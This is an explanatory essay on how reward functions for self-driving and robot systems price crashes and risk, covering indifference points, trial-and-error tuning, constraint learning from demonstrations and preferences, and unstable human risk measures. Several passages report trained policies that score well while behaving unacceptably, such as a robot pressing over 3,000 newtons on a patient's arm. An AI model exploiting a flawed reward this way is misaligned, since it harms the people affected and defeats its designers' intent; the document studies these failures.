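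The table also doesn't predict how often cars would crash. Under all nine reward functions, arriving is worth more than crashing, so a learner has a reason to avoid collisions and may end up far safer than the indifference point. The indifference point matters most when the car cannot drive safely, such as in a snowstorm, when people sometimes stay home but a car using these reward functions would set out. The audit covers research systems, one of them built for a racing game, and contains no evidence about the cars that companies run on public roads. A company can combine a lax reward function with a strict safety filter that makes the car keep its distance.

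### The other sanity checks

Knox and colleagues propose eight checks for any reward function, including the comparison of outcomes and the indifference point. Failing any of the first five checks in this table reveals a flaw, while failing one of the last three is only a warning.

| Check | What to look for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Rewards for a style of driving, not for outcomes | 13 of 19 used shaping |
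| Preference order | A worse trip with a higher return | 7 of 9 |
| Indifference point | More risk than people accept | 9 of 9 |
| Loopholes | Unwanted behavior that earns reward | No blatant cases |
| Missing attributes | Outcomes that matter but have no term | 10 of 10 |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms that count the same outcome | No count given |
| Trial and error | Numbers tuned until training works | 8 of 8 teams that described their process |
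| Incomplete description | No step length, discount factor or ending rule | 9 of 10 |

Shaping means adding rewards for behavior the designer expects to help, such as staying in the middle of the lane, so that the system learns faster. Some forms of shaping provably leave the best policy unchanged. Of the ten papers studied closely, eight used shaping, and none of the eight mentioned such a guarantee or separated the shaping rewards from the real goal. Shaping can work against safety. For example, one reward function subtracted points for every lane change, which discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

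The finding on missing attributes is the most subjective. Knox and colleagues judged each reward function against their own list of what a driving reward should cover, including fuel, wear, passengers' experience and obeying the law.

### Would a stricter penalty stop the car from learning?

There is a good defence of low crash penalties. A system crashes constantly when it starts learning. If each crash carries a very large penalty, the system correctly learns that staying parked scores better than driving, so it never gets the practice it needs to improve.

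At 1 point per kilometre, an agent early in training that crashes every 50 km earns 50 points between crashes. A crash penalty of 100 makes staying parked the better choice, while a penalty of 20 keeps driving worthwhile. On this view, the low numbers in the audit are meant to help the agent learn, not to define acceptable risk.

Knox and colleagues reply that a penalty chosen this way depends on how well the system currently drives, but the goal should not depend on that. Once the car crashes only once every 1,000 km, the penalty could be almost 1,000 without making the car stay parked. They suggest basing the real penalty on the risk people would accept, starting training with a much smaller one, and raising it to the real value as the driving improves. Designers can also begin with a policy that already drives reasonably well.

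This answers the objection in principle, because the final reward function would represent risk accurately. It is less clear whether it works in practice. Knox and colleagues did not try it and leave a demonstration to future research. Raising the penalty also makes it hard again to learn from large penalties for rare crashes, and this happens at the end of training, when crashes are rarest. Lagrangian training also changes the penalty along the way, but the limit determines its final value, whereas with a planned increase the designer still has to calculate it.

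The papers in the audit each gave only one penalty, but a research team could publish both the penalty it used for training and the one that represents the risk it accepts.

### Tuning by trial and error

Eight of the ten teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their reward functions. All eight followed roughly the same steps of writing a weighted sum of terms, training a system, looking at how it drove, and changing the weights or terms until they were satisfied. The crash penalty was whatever number produced acceptable driving in that simulator with that learning algorithm, and the crash rate it implied was a by-product.

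Knox and colleagues accept trial and error when designers use it on shaping rewards that are kept separate from the goal, or when designers revise the goal itself because watching the system has taught them something about what they want. They object to designers changing the task definition so that a particular algorithm does well at it.

Several of the same researchers then tested the effects of this habit in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023). They first ran computational experiments that varied the learning algorithm and its settings, and found that reward functions were overfitted to them. A reward function that worked well with a particular algorithm, learning rate or discount factor could do much worse when any of these changed, and the ranking of reward functions under one set-up was largely unrelated to their ranking under another. A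 crash penalty that produced safe driving in earlier tests may therefore not do so after a routine change to the learning software.

Booth and colleagues followed this with a controlled study of 30 experts, who designed reward functions under conditions meant to resemble their normal work. The experts overfitted too. They also tended to rate each situation and action individually, by how good or bad it was compared with others, although the algorithm maximises the total reward over the whole run. The study found that this short-sighted approach led to reward functions that described the wrong task. Thirty is a reasonable sample for a study of specialists, but the exercise was not a real driving project with a safety team and a budget.

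The roundabout reward in the audit shows how the mistake can arise. It penalizes a crash by 10 points, plus 1 for leaving the lane, while a car driving at 5 m/s earns the maximum of 4.9 points every tenth of a second. Less than a quarter of a second of driving at that speed therefore offsets both penalties. This is easy to miss when comparing rewards one step at a time, because the crash looks clearly worse than anything else that can happen in a step.

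Language models now do part of this work, but its basic pattern hasn't changed. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which a language model writes a reward function, another program trains a simulated robot on it, and the language model revises the function using feedback on the result. None of the tasks involves driving. Most of the reward functions are still weighted sums, and later rounds mainly adjust the weights. Only four of the 30 design choices tested clearly improved performance.

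High scores did not guarantee acceptable behavior. One policy for scratching a patient's itch scored well on the benchmark's own reward, even though the simulated robot once pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. Nine of the 67 policies for walking or crawling reached at least three quarters of the benchmark's reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. There were only two raters, both members of the research team, so their finer judgements deserve little weight, but the force on the arm does not depend on those judgements.

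Designers could instead check how closely a reward function's ranking of possible behavior matches a person's ranking, using a measure proposed in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025). These rankings cover probability distributions over trips, so in principle the measure can detect a wrong attitude to risk as well as a wrong order of outcomes. The paper warns that the measure may mislead designers if the stated preferences do not reflect what the person believes.

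### A driving reward from 2025

Later work on driving rewards took up the audit's criticisms. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, found that most publications still added the reward terms together and set the collision penalty by hand. The penalty was hard to interpret because its effect depended on the size of every other term. In its simplest form, it also penalized a slow scrape as much as hitting a pedestrian at speed.

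They repeat one of the audit's warnings, using the example of an obstacle blocking the road. A human driver would wait, but a car that loses points for every moment of delay may score better by driving into the obstacle. In the audit's junction task, the car loses 0.05 points for each second it waits and 10 points for a crash, so without a time limit, waiting more than 200 seconds loses more points than crashing.

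Abouelazm and colleagues found no general method for validating driving rewards apart from the eight checks, which they consider hard to carry out by hand in complex traffic. Their view is reasonable when checking for loopholes, since nobody can list every odd behavior a reward function might encourage, but calculating the indifference point takes only a few lines of arithmetic.

All three reviewers also worked on a new reward function meant to fix these problems. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2025) removes the penalty for running out of time, which could punish a car for waiting at a junction. It makes the collision penalty grow with speed and adds a continuous penalty for getting too close to other vehicles, based partly on the distances in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, Mobileye's rules for safe driving.

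The indifference formula applies to this reward function as well. Arriving in the right position earns 50 points, and a crash at speed $v$ costs

$$50 \times \left(0.5 + 0.5\,\frac{v}{6}\right),$$

where 6 m/s is the top speed. At the intended speed of 4 m/s, a crash costs 41.7 points. The car also earns points for progress, two thirds of a point per step at that speed. Let $N$ be the total progress reward for the route, count parking as 0, and assume that no other vehicle comes close enough to trigger the new risk penalty. The number of completed trips per crash at the indifference point is then

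$$\frac{41.7 - N/2}{N + 50}.$$

The paper does not state the length of a step or of the route, so $N$ is unknown, but the fraction is at most 0.83, its value when $N$ is zero. Driving therefore earns more reward on average than parking whenever at least 45% of trips succeed, even if all the others end in a crash. The threshold is lower on longer routes. Once the route takes more than 125 steps, $N$ exceeds 83, and driving earns more than staying parked even if the car is certain to crash halfway.

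Close traffic makes the reward function stricter, because the risk penalty reduces the value of driving. In tests, 73.1% of the trained car's trips succeeded in the lightest traffic, with an average return of 0.78. In the heaviest traffic, 48.4% succeeded, with an average return of −0.10. These returns are on a different scale from the 50-point rewards, but if zero still corresponds to parking, driving breaks even at a success rate of roughly 50%.

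Adding the risk penalty to an otherwise identical reward function reduced collisions from 35.5% to 19.6% of trips in the lightest traffic and from 62.7% to 38.8% in the heaviest. This gain was partly offset by an increase in trips that ended off the road, from almost nothing to 7.3% and 12.8%, respectively. The researchers tested the car in the CARLA simulator, at junctions without traffic lights, and nobody proposed to put it on a street. Still, Abouelazm and colleagues cite the audit as a main motivation for their work, and their collision penalty would still fail the audit's test of risk tolerance by a wide margin.

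### Reading the trade-off from behavior

An outsider who has the finished car but not its reward function needs a different method. In *Ethics2vec*, Bontempi (2025) proposes inferring the trade-off from the system's behavior. He assumes that this behavior is optimal for some weighting of the harms involved, and works backwards to find the weights.

Take a car that must decide whether to brake for an object ahead, which may be a pedestrian or an empty bag. It brakes when its estimate of the danger passes a threshold. A slightly lower threshold would make it brake for more pedestrians but also for more bags. If the threshold is optimal, the gain and the loss from a small change must balance, so

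$$\frac{\text{cost of braking for a bag}}{\text{cost of missing a pedestrian}} = \frac{\Delta\,\text{share of pedestrians braked for}}{\Delta\,\text{share of bags braked for}} \times \frac{\text{number of pedestrians}}{\text{number of bags}}.$$

Suppose that 1 object in 100 is a pedestrian and the rest are bags, and that a slightly lower threshold would catch 1 more of every 1,000 pedestrians but also brake for 2 more of every 1,000 bags. The lower threshold would then catch 1 more pedestrian for every 198 additional needless stops (0.5 × 1/99 = 1/198). Keeping the current threshold therefore amounts to treating a missed pedestrian as about 198 times as bad as a needless stop.

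The result depends on where the car drives. If 1 object in 10 is a pedestrian and the car behaves the same way, the ratio is only 1 to 18. Bontempi imagines a car that learned to drive in the Arizona desert and then moves to central Naples. An owner there who accepts its driving style implicitly puts a lower weight on human life than the designers did.

He tested the method on 20 simulated decision-makers with known cost ratios and reconstructed the ratios from their decisions. In another simulation, a car had four hours to cover 250 km, and he compared ten ways of choosing its speed by how much accident risk each accepted for a better chance of arriving on time. He had to assume he knew how the risks of an accident and of arriving late changed with speed. With a real car, someone would have to estimate those relationships from accident records, and the braking example needs a log of what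 each object really was.

The assumption that the behavior is optimal is harder to defend. A threshold may be a default setting that no one examined, or the result of training that stopped too early. In either case, the ratio still describes how the car trades one harm against another, but it is not evidence that anyone chose that trade-off.

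## Can risk limits be learned from human behaviour and judgements?

A delivery company that does not know what crash limit to set could look at how its human drivers behave, or show people pairs of trips and ask which they prefer. Researchers have methods for turning both kinds of evidence into reward functions and, more recently, into constraints. These methods are fairly good at finding what people avoid, but finding how much risk people accept is much harder, because very different attitudes to risk can lead to the same choices.

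### Inferring a reward from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would explain a person's behaviour, but there is always more than one. For example, Scobee and Sastry (2019) point out in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that every possible behaviour is optimal for a reward function that always gives zero.

The usual remedy is to assume that people choose better options more often than worse ones, but not always. In the maximum entropy model, the probability that a person follows a path $\xi$ with total reward $R(\xi)$ is

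$$P(\xi) = \frac{e^{\beta R(\xi)}}{Z},$$

where $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the better option and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The learner starts with a guess at the reward function and predicts how people with that reward would behave. It then adjusts the guess to make the recorded behaviour more probable, and repeats until the predictions match the records. When chance affects the result, as with crashes, a related version of the model uses expected returns.

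Suppose the only unknown is a driver's penalty $C$ for a crash, and he takes the slow route on 90 trips and the fast route on 10. With $\beta$ = 1, the model predicts $e^{0.00099C - 2}$ slow trips for every fast one. Matching the observed ratio of 9 gives a penalty of about 4,240. With $\beta$ = 2, the same trips give about 3,130. The inferred penalty therefore depends on how consistent we assume the driver is.

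We learn even less from a perfectly consistent driver. If he takes the slow route on all 100 trips and $\beta$ is 1, the best-fitting penalty is about 14,600, which gives his record a probability of 96%. But a penalty of 10,000 gives it 93%, and 100,000 gives it 91%, so his record barely helps us distinguish between penalties that differ by a factor of ten.

### Inferring a reward from comparisons

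People can also judge behaviour that they could not demonstrate themselves. The standard model of such judgements, the Bradley–Terry model, gives the probability that a person prefers option A to option B as

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(V(A) - V(B))}},$$

where $V$ is the value of each option to that person. If the values are equal, the probability is one half, and it approaches 1 as A becomes much better. The learner collects many comparisons, fits a reward function that makes the recorded answers as probable as possible, and then trains a policy to maximise that reward. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and developers use it widely for language models.

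It is less obvious what people value when they watch a clip. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (Lin and Brown, 2026) describes two common assumptions. One is that people add up the rewards in the clip. The other is that they judge each action by how far it falls short of the best action available at the time.

The difference matters a great deal for risk. Suppose a person assigns a crash a penalty of 5,000 and watches two clips, a fast trip and a slow trip, neither of which ends in a crash. If she adds up the rewards in each clip, she compares 10 with 8 and has an 88% chance of preferring the fast trip. If she judges the decision to take each route, she compares expected returns of 5 and 7.95 and has a 95% chance of preferring the slow trip. A designer who makes the wrong assumption about how she judges the clips will misinterpret her answers.

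Even when some clips show a crash, comparing finished trips reveals that people dislike crashes, but not how much risk they would accept to save time. With $\beta$ = 1, a person who assigns a crash a penalty of only 10 will prefer an uneventful trip to the same trip with a crash more than 99.99% of the time, and so will a person who assigns it a penalty of a million. To learn how much risk people would accept, the designer has to ask about the risks themselves, for example by stating the crash probability of each route.

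### Looking for shortcuts that nobody takes

Inverse constraint learning assumes the reward is known and infers only the limits that people respect. If people never take a path that would earn more reward than the ones they do take, a constraint may forbid it.

Scobee and Sastry made this idea precise using the maximum entropy model. A constraint removes some paths from the choices available, which raises the probability of every path that remains. The best explanation is therefore the constraint that rules out the most probable paths without ruling out anything people did. Their algorithm builds it up gradually:

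1. Predict how people would behave with the known reward and no constraint.
2. For each state, action or feature that never appears in the records, calculate the share of predicted paths that include it.
3. Forbid the one with the largest share.
4. Repeat with the new ban in place, and stop when another ban would barely improve the match.

In the delivery example, with rewards of 10, 8 and 0 and $\beta$ = 1, the model predicts that drivers take the fast route 88% of the time and the slow route 12%. If the records contain 20 trips, all on the slow route, their probability under the model is less than one in a billion billion. Forbidding the fast route raises that probability to 99%. Also forbidding drivers to stay parked would add less than one percentage point, so the algorithm stops.

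Scobee and Sastry tested the method on recordings of 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. They divided the floor into one-foot squares and learned the ordinary reward from people crossing the same space when it was empty. The algorithm found the obstacle but did not mark every square it covered, and it also forbade three free squares. In a simulated grid, it missed a real ban on one diagonal move because the move led away from the goal, so nobody would have used it even if it were allowed.

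The original method needs demonstrations with no violations. A single fast trip among 10,000 slow ones would stop the algorithm from forbidding the fast route. Its formula is also exact only when actions have predictable results. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (McPherson, Stocking and Sastry, 2021) extends the method to actions with uncertain results and estimates the person's risk tolerance along with the constraint. An action is permitted if its probability of leading to a forbidden state is below a threshold, which is the same kind of limit as the delivery owner's. But for a driver who always takes the slow route, any threshold from 1 in 100,000 up to just below 1 in 1,000 explains the records equally well.

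### Which constraint did the learner find?

In *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) explain that methods for learning constraints from behaviour assume the reward is known, because many combinations of rewards and constraints fit the same behaviour. But the assumed reward can be wrong. If drivers avoid the fast route because they find motorways tiring, a learner whose reward includes only pay will wrongly infer that the route is forbidden.

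Even with the right reward, many constraints usually fit the recorded behaviour. Most methods choose the smallest, which leaves the system free to do things that no one has shown to be safe. Liu and colleagues also describe a much stricter method, which permits only mixtures of the recorded behaviour. It doesn't need the reward, but it may perform badly on new tasks. In the delivery example, it would never allow a new route, however safe. With another method, the designer sets a confidence level and gets a constraint that is, with that confidence, at least as strict as the true one. This method can also indicate when the designer has collected enough demonstrations.

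Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) prove in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* that constraint learning recovers the states from which failure is inevitable, not just the failure itself. Even with plentiful records of safe driving, a learner cannot tell whether the rule was "don't hit the tree" or "don't get into a position where you must hit the tree", because both rules lead to the same behaviour.

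The positions from which a crash is unavoidable depend on the vehicle. At 20 metres per second, a lorry that brakes at 4 m/s² needs 50 metres to stop, while a van that brakes at 8 m/s² needs 25. A constraint learned from lorry drivers would therefore keep the van twice as far from a wall as necessary. The problem is milder when the constraint is learned from a vehicle with better brakes and applied to one with worse brakes. A constraint learned from a vehicle that could stop instantly would mark the position of the wall, and a planner that knows the lorry's brakes could then calculate where the lorry must start braking.

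Qadri and colleagues checked the theory with a simulated car and a round obstacle, using about 200 demonstrations from trained policies. The learned constraints resembled the calculated sets of states from which a collision is unavoidable, and the set was larger for a car with weaker control over its speed and steering. To approximate the true failure set, they suggest learning constraints from several vehicles and keeping only the states that all of them avoid, but they have not yet tried this.

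Another practical problem is that learners often need to see or try unsafe behaviour. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) avoid this in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* by using only safe demonstrations to learn a local model of how the machine moves. Their method uses the model to generate nearby behaviour that would have earned more reward, and treats the expert's failure to choose it as evidence that it was forbidden. It also looks for places where the expert could have increased the reward with a small change but didn't. In simulated robot tasks, the method recovered constraints better than earlier methods that learn from fixed data. It relies heavily on the expert having a good reason to forgo reward, because a hesitant or badly informed expert would produce the same evidence.

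Most tests in this field use simulations, often with a constraint that the researchers chose and hid from the learner. One set of tests uses recorded traffic from German motorways, with targets such as a speed below 40 m/s and a gap of at least 20 metres. Liu and colleagues warn that such fixed limits may be too lax or too strict, because a safe gap depends on speed, traffic and weather. Under the following-distance rule described earlier, two cars at 20 m/s needed a gap of 56.5 metres.

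### Different drivers, same route

Suppose a driver always takes the slow route. He may assign a large penalty to each crash. At the true crash rates, any penalty between 2,020 and 800,000 would explain his choice. He may instead obey a limit of 1 crash in 10,000 trips, however large the reward for taking the fast route.

Or he may price a crash at only 500 while believing that crashes are five times likelier than they are. In his mind, the expected returns are

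$$\text{fast: } 10 - 500 \times \frac{5}{1{,}000} = 7.5 \qquad \text{slow: } 8 - 500 \times \frac{5}{100{,}000} = 7.975,$$

so he takes the slow route. At the true crash rates, the expected returns would be 9.5 and 7.995, and he would take the fast one.

An observer who assumes that the driver knows the crash rates will conclude that he assigns a crash a penalty above 2,020, at least four times the real figure. More records of the same kind will not correct this mistake, because his choices depend only on the penalty multiplied by the probability he believes. A penalty of 500 with a fivefold exaggeration of the crash rates therefore produces the same choices as a penalty of 2,500 with accurate beliefs. The observer can also underestimate the penalty. A driver who assigns a crash a penalty of 10,000 but believes crashes are ten times rarer than they are will take the fast route, and a system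 that learns from him will treat crashes as much less serious than he does.

Changing the conditions can separate these explanations. In this table, each column changes one thing about the usual trip.

| Driver | Usual trip | Fast route pays 11 | Fast route pays 60 | Fast route's crash rate falls to 9 in 100,000 | Driver learns the true crash rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price of 500, believes crashes are five times likelier | Slow | Fast | Fast | Fast | Fast |
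| Price of 2,500 | Slow | Fast | Fast | Fast | Slow |
| Price of 50,000 | Slow | Slow | Fast | Slow | Slow |
| Limit of 1 in 10,000 | Slow | Slow | Slow | Fast | Slow |

All four drivers give the same result on the usual trip, and no single change distinguishes all of them. Changing pay alone cannot reveal mistaken beliefs, because the drivers in the top two rows respond to it identically. Giving drivers accurate crash figures does reveal mistaken beliefs, provided they believe the figures.

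Researchers also study how to choose informative situations. The algorithm in *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) picks starting points and goals for new demonstrations to reduce uncertainty about the constraint as much as possible. Using real traffic raises an ethical problem, because offering drivers 60 for the fast route tempts them to take a 1 in 1,000 risk of a crash. A simulator avoids the danger, but people may choose differently when the consequences are not real.

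A ban and a penalty can explain the same driving but lead to different choices in a new setting, as an example from Liu and colleagues shows. A route through a certain spot earns 10, a detour earns 9, and the expert always takes the detour. A learner can explain this with a ban on the spot or with a penalty of, say, 1.5 for entering it. If the detour earns only 8 in a new setting, a system that learned the ban still takes the detour, but one that learned the penalty goes through the spot, because the direct route is worth 8.5.

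Liu and colleagues present this as a difference in how constraints and penalties generalise. This difference does not show that learning a constraint is always safer or more faithful. If the expert was weighing one thing against another, a learned ban would be wrong, and it could make the system refuse a small risk in an emergency when the expert would have accepted it. The records from the original setting are not enough to determine whether the expert was following a ban or making a trade-off.

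### Modelling the attitude to risk

All the calculations so far assume that people judge a gamble by its average result. Risk-sensitive inverse reinforcement learning drops this assumption and also estimates a person's attitude to risk. One example is *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* (2017). In another study from that year, Majumdar and colleagues represent this attitude with coherent risk measures, a family that includes conditional value at risk (CVaR).

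A driver's choices may not reveal whether he is averse to risk or simply assigns a large penalty to a crash. Suppose a driver considers only the average over the worst 1% of trips on each route. Crashes make up a tenth of those trips on the fast route and 1 in 1,000 on the slow route, in both cases 100 times the crash probability over all trips. If he assigns a crash a penalty of 25, he makes the same choices as a driver who averages over all trips and assigns a penalty of 2,500. Their choices could differ only if the crash probability were above 1%, which no sensible company would test on the road.

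*Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2017) draws on prospect theory, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's description of how people actually make risky choices. In this theory, people judge results as gains or losses relative to a reference point, and losses weigh more than equal gains. The paper builds these features into a model of an agent that learns from experience, then fits the model's parameters to observed behaviour.

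The same approach works with comparisons. In *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026) use a later version, cumulative prospect theory, in which people also give rare events more weight than their probability justifies. A common formula for the weight of an event with probability $p$ is

$$w(p) = e^{-(-\ln p)^{\gamma}}.$$

When the exponent $\gamma$ is 1, the weight equals the probability. One of the exponents that Tung and colleagues take from Tversky and Kahneman's estimates is 0.69, which gives a probability of 1 in 1,000 a weight of about 2.2% and a probability of 1 in 100,000 a weight of about 0.45%.

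These weights can be applied to the delivery vehicle's routes by replacing each crash probability with its weight and leaving out the rest of the theory. A driver then prefers the slow route to the fast one if his penalty for a crash is above about 111, and prefers it to staying parked if the penalty is below about 1,770. An observer who assumes that he uses the true probabilities would put the penalty between 2,020 and 800,000. The two ranges do not overlap because the observer has mistaken the way the driver weighs probabilities for the value he puts on avoiding a crash.

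Tung and colleagues used a simulated robot moving among pedestrians to test whether a learner can avoid this mistake. The robot had seven possible actions, such as slowing down or turning left. They simulated each action 50 times per scene and recorded the distance to pedestrians, how far pedestrians had to deviate, the robot's progress, the smoothness of its path and the number of collisions. Artificial users then compared the actions. Some judged by averages, and others followed cumulative prospect theory with either the standard parameters or stronger ones.

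When the artificial users followed prospect theory, a learner that allowed for this chose better actions than a simpler one that assumed users judged by averages. It improved steadily with more comparisons, while the simpler learner levelled off at a worse result. When the users did judge by averages, the simpler learner did better because the other had unnecessary parameters to estimate.

No human took part in the experiment, so it shows only that a learner benefits from having the right model of the person. It also provides little evidence about very rare accidents. With 50 simulations per action, the smallest estimated probability above zero is 2%, and a 1 in 1,000 collision would not appear in about 95% of cases. Tung and colleagues score an action by its value to the simulated user, including the user's exaggeration of rare events, so a learner that reproduces the exaggeration does well.

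Suppose the driver assigns a crash a penalty of 500 and takes the slow route only because he overweights small probabilities. If he would want to correct this overweighting as an error, a real vehicle should take the fast route, even though he has always refused it. The vehicle should take the slow route if the overweighting is part of how he wants risk treated. The designer cannot tell which is true from a better model of his choices, and should ask him before correcting anything on his behalf.

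### Learning a shared limit from a crowd

A company will usually collect judgements from many people, who want different things, but Lin and Brown assume that these people agree about safety. They model each person's reward as the sum of a personal part and a shared part. The shared part is $-K$ for any unsafe action in an unsafe state and 0 otherwise.

They prove that everyone will prefer every safe clip to every unsafe one if

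$$K > 2L \max |r_{\text{user}}|,$$

where $L$ is the number of steps in a clip and $r_{\text{user}}$ is the personal reward for a step. The reason is simple. Two clips can differ in personal reward by at most $2L$ times the largest step reward, so a bigger penalty always decides the comparison. For clips of 50 steps with personal rewards between −1 and 1, $K$ must be above 100. With unlimited data, a single reward function learned from the whole crowd will then also rank every safe clip above every unsafe one.

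This result helps identify which outcomes people reject, but it does not determine how heavily to penalise the risk of a crash. A delivery trip is one step with a reward of at most 10, so a shared crash penalty just above 20 would make everyone prefer any trip without a crash to any trip with one. Yet a vehicle with a crash penalty of 21 takes the fast route, because it would choose the slow one only if the penalty were above 2,020. The crowd's agreement about crashes is consistent with a penalty of 21 and with one above 2,020.

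Lin and Brown identify a related difficulty. When a designer adds the learned reward to the reward for a new task, someone has to choose the weight between them, and the results are very sensitive to that choice. The learned reward also contains people's personal goals. If one group supplies enough of the comparisons, the learned ranking becomes that group's ranking. With ten possible clips, Lin and Brown's formula implies that this is guaranteed once the group's share passes a threshold. The threshold is between 50% and 90%, depending on how far apart the group ranks the clips that people disagree about.

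In one of their experiments, a simulated robot had to avoid certain regions. Most users wanted it to stand still, while others wanted it to move, and the majority contributed ten times as much data. The learned reward scored safe behaviour above unsafe behaviour, as the theorem predicts, but it also overvalued standing still. A delivery vehicle trained on such a reward might appear cautious when it was driving slowly only because other people preferred slow traffic.

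The proposed alternative combines behaviours instead of rewards. The system first learns a set of skills from the comparisons, each matching what some group of people prefers. Since all the groups avoid unsafe actions, all the skills should avoid them too. A second policy then chooses among the skills to earn the reward for the new task. In simulated safety tasks and a small test resembling a language model's work, the method greatly reduced unsafe behaviour. It performed the tasks about as well as systems trained with the true safety signal, and it handled unbalanced data much better.

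The method assumes that people share a view of safety. They plausibly agree about hitting a pedestrian, but they are less likely to agree on an acceptable crash rate for deliveries, because residents along the route bear the risk while customers get their parcels sooner. If those groups disagree about the limit itself, there is no shared penalty to find, and a system that learned its skills from the more tolerant group would also apply that group's tolerance for risk to the new task.

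### Separate models for helpfulness and harm

Developers of language models face a similar problem, since they want answers that are both helpful and harmless. A single set of comparisons does not show whether a person rejected an answer because it was useless or dangerous. Safe RLHF, introduced by Dai and colleagues in 2023, separates the two judgements. One model learns a reward from people's labels for helpfulness, and another learns a cost from their labels for harm. Lagrangian training then raises the reward while keeping the cost within a limit.

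Chittepu and colleagues continued this line of work in 2025. Lin and Brown note that Safe RLHF needs a separate type of label for each objective, and they consider it more realistic to assume that people's preferences mix several unknown objectives. Their method avoids these labels by assuming that safety is what the crowd has in common. Collecting separate labels takes more work, but people then say directly which answers they consider harmful.

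Separate labels do not produce a limit by themselves. The Bradley–Terry model predicts comparisons only from differences in score. If two answers have harm scores of 2 and 5, adding 100 to both leaves every predicted comparison unchanged, but a limit of 3 would now exclude both answers. People therefore also have to judge whether individual answers are acceptable, to fix the limit's place on the scale.

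The limit then usually applies to an average. As with crashes, many harmless answers can therefore offset a few very dangerous ones, unless the cost counts dangerous answers directly.

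## Do people report the risks they really accept?

The owner of the delivery vehicle says he accepts 1 crash in 10,000 trips. Even if the designer encodes that figure exactly, it may not be the risk he really accepts. He may have no settled attitude to risk, so a different question would have produced a different number. He may misjudge small probabilities. He may answer differently from how he would act, because nothing is at stake when he answers. Or he may know what risk he accepts but benefit from reporting a different figure. These problems need different remedies. For example, rewarding truthful answers discourages lying but doesn't help if he has no settled preference to report.

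### Different tests find different risk-takers

If people have a stable attitude to risk, different ways of measuring it should give similar results. *The risk elicitation puzzle* (Pedroni, Frey and colleagues, 2017) tested this with 1,507 healthy adults and six tasks, all played for real money. In the balloon task, participants pump up a simulated balloon, earning more with each pump but losing the money if it bursts. In the card task, they turn over cards that add to their winnings until they stop or hit a losing card. Participants counted as risk-seeking in a task if they took more risk than someone who cared only about average winnings.

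| Task | Risk-seeking participants |
|---|---|
| Balloon | 0% |
| Price lists | 16% |
| Adaptive lotteries | 23% |
| Holt and Laury gambles | 24% |
| Marbles | 32% |
| Cards | 79% |

Only 13% of participants fell on the same side in all six tasks, compared with 9% when the researchers shuffled the results at random. The order of participants from most to least bold also differed between tasks. A rank correlation is 1 when two tasks put people in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated, and the correlations ranged from 0.06 to 0.34. Correcting for measurement error changed little. Pedroni and colleagues suggest that people may construct their preferences while they answer.

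*Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits* (Frey, Pedroni and colleagues, 2017) analysed 39 measures from the same people: 22 from questionnaires about attitudes, 9 from tasks such as the balloon task, and 8 from questions about how often people smoke, gamble or do other risky things. The average correlation between a questionnaire score and a task score was 0.06, so one predicts less than 0.5% of the variation in the other.

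People's attitudes to risk do show some stability. When 109 participants came back six months later, their questionnaire scores had an average correlation of 0.68 with the earlier ones, compared with 0.46 for the tasks. A general factor that Frey and colleagues extracted, mainly from the self-reports, was more stable still, at 0.85. The self-reports were thus more consistent than the choices made for money, although many economists distrust self-reports because respondents have nothing at stake. The answers may be stable because they reflect a stable self-image, which may not match how the person behaves.

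The two 2017 studies share their participants, so they are not independent evidence. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, found the same pattern in a much larger collection of 358 measures and 579,114 respondents. The average correlation between measures was 0.17. Attitude questions had an average correlation of 0.41 with each other, but the average between measures of different kinds was only about 0.1 or less. The tasks were also far less reliable than the questionnaires (0.25 against 0.61, where 1 means no random error). Yet differences in reliability explained less than 1% of the variation in how well measures agreed, so random error is not the main reason they disagree.

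A designer can therefore use a questionnaire to sort customers into more and less cautious groups, and the groups will be fairly stable. But a questionnaire only ranks people, and a score of seven out of ten for willingness to take risks does not convert into a crash rate. A task that asks people to choose between gambles does produce a number, but the number depends on the task. Most of these measures also concern a person's own money or health, while the delivery owner accepts risk on behalf of whoever is on the road.

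### One crash, three prices

In Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, people overweight rare events, an effect called probability weighting. They do this even when they know the true probabilities, so giving them correct information doesn't necessarily remove the effect.

Suppose a crash outside a resident's house would destroy her $1,000 fence. The designer asks how much she would need to be paid to accept a given probability of that crash. The resident weights probabilities by the formula from the previous section, with an exponent of 0.69, and otherwise judges the gamble by its average outcome. The designer assumes she uses the true probabilities, so he divides her answer by the probability of a crash to estimate how much a crash would cost her.

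| Probability of a crash | Average loss | Payment she asks for | Cost of a crash that the designer infers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $1.00 | $22.50 | $22,500 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $0.10 | $9.78 | $97,800 |
| 1 in 100,000 | $0.01 | $4.53 | $453,000 |

The fence is the same in every row, but the inferred cost grows twentyfold. A survey can reveal this problem only if it covers at least two probabilities, so that the inferred costs can be compared. The table also shows why people may give designers little credit for safety improvements. When the risk falls tenfold, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, her payment falls by only a little more than half.

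The exact weights are extrapolations, because researchers fitted the formula to gambles with much larger probabilities. Kahneman and Tversky observed in 1979 that people sometimes ignore very unlikely events instead of overweighting them, so a resident might treat 1 in 10,000 as zero and ask for nothing.

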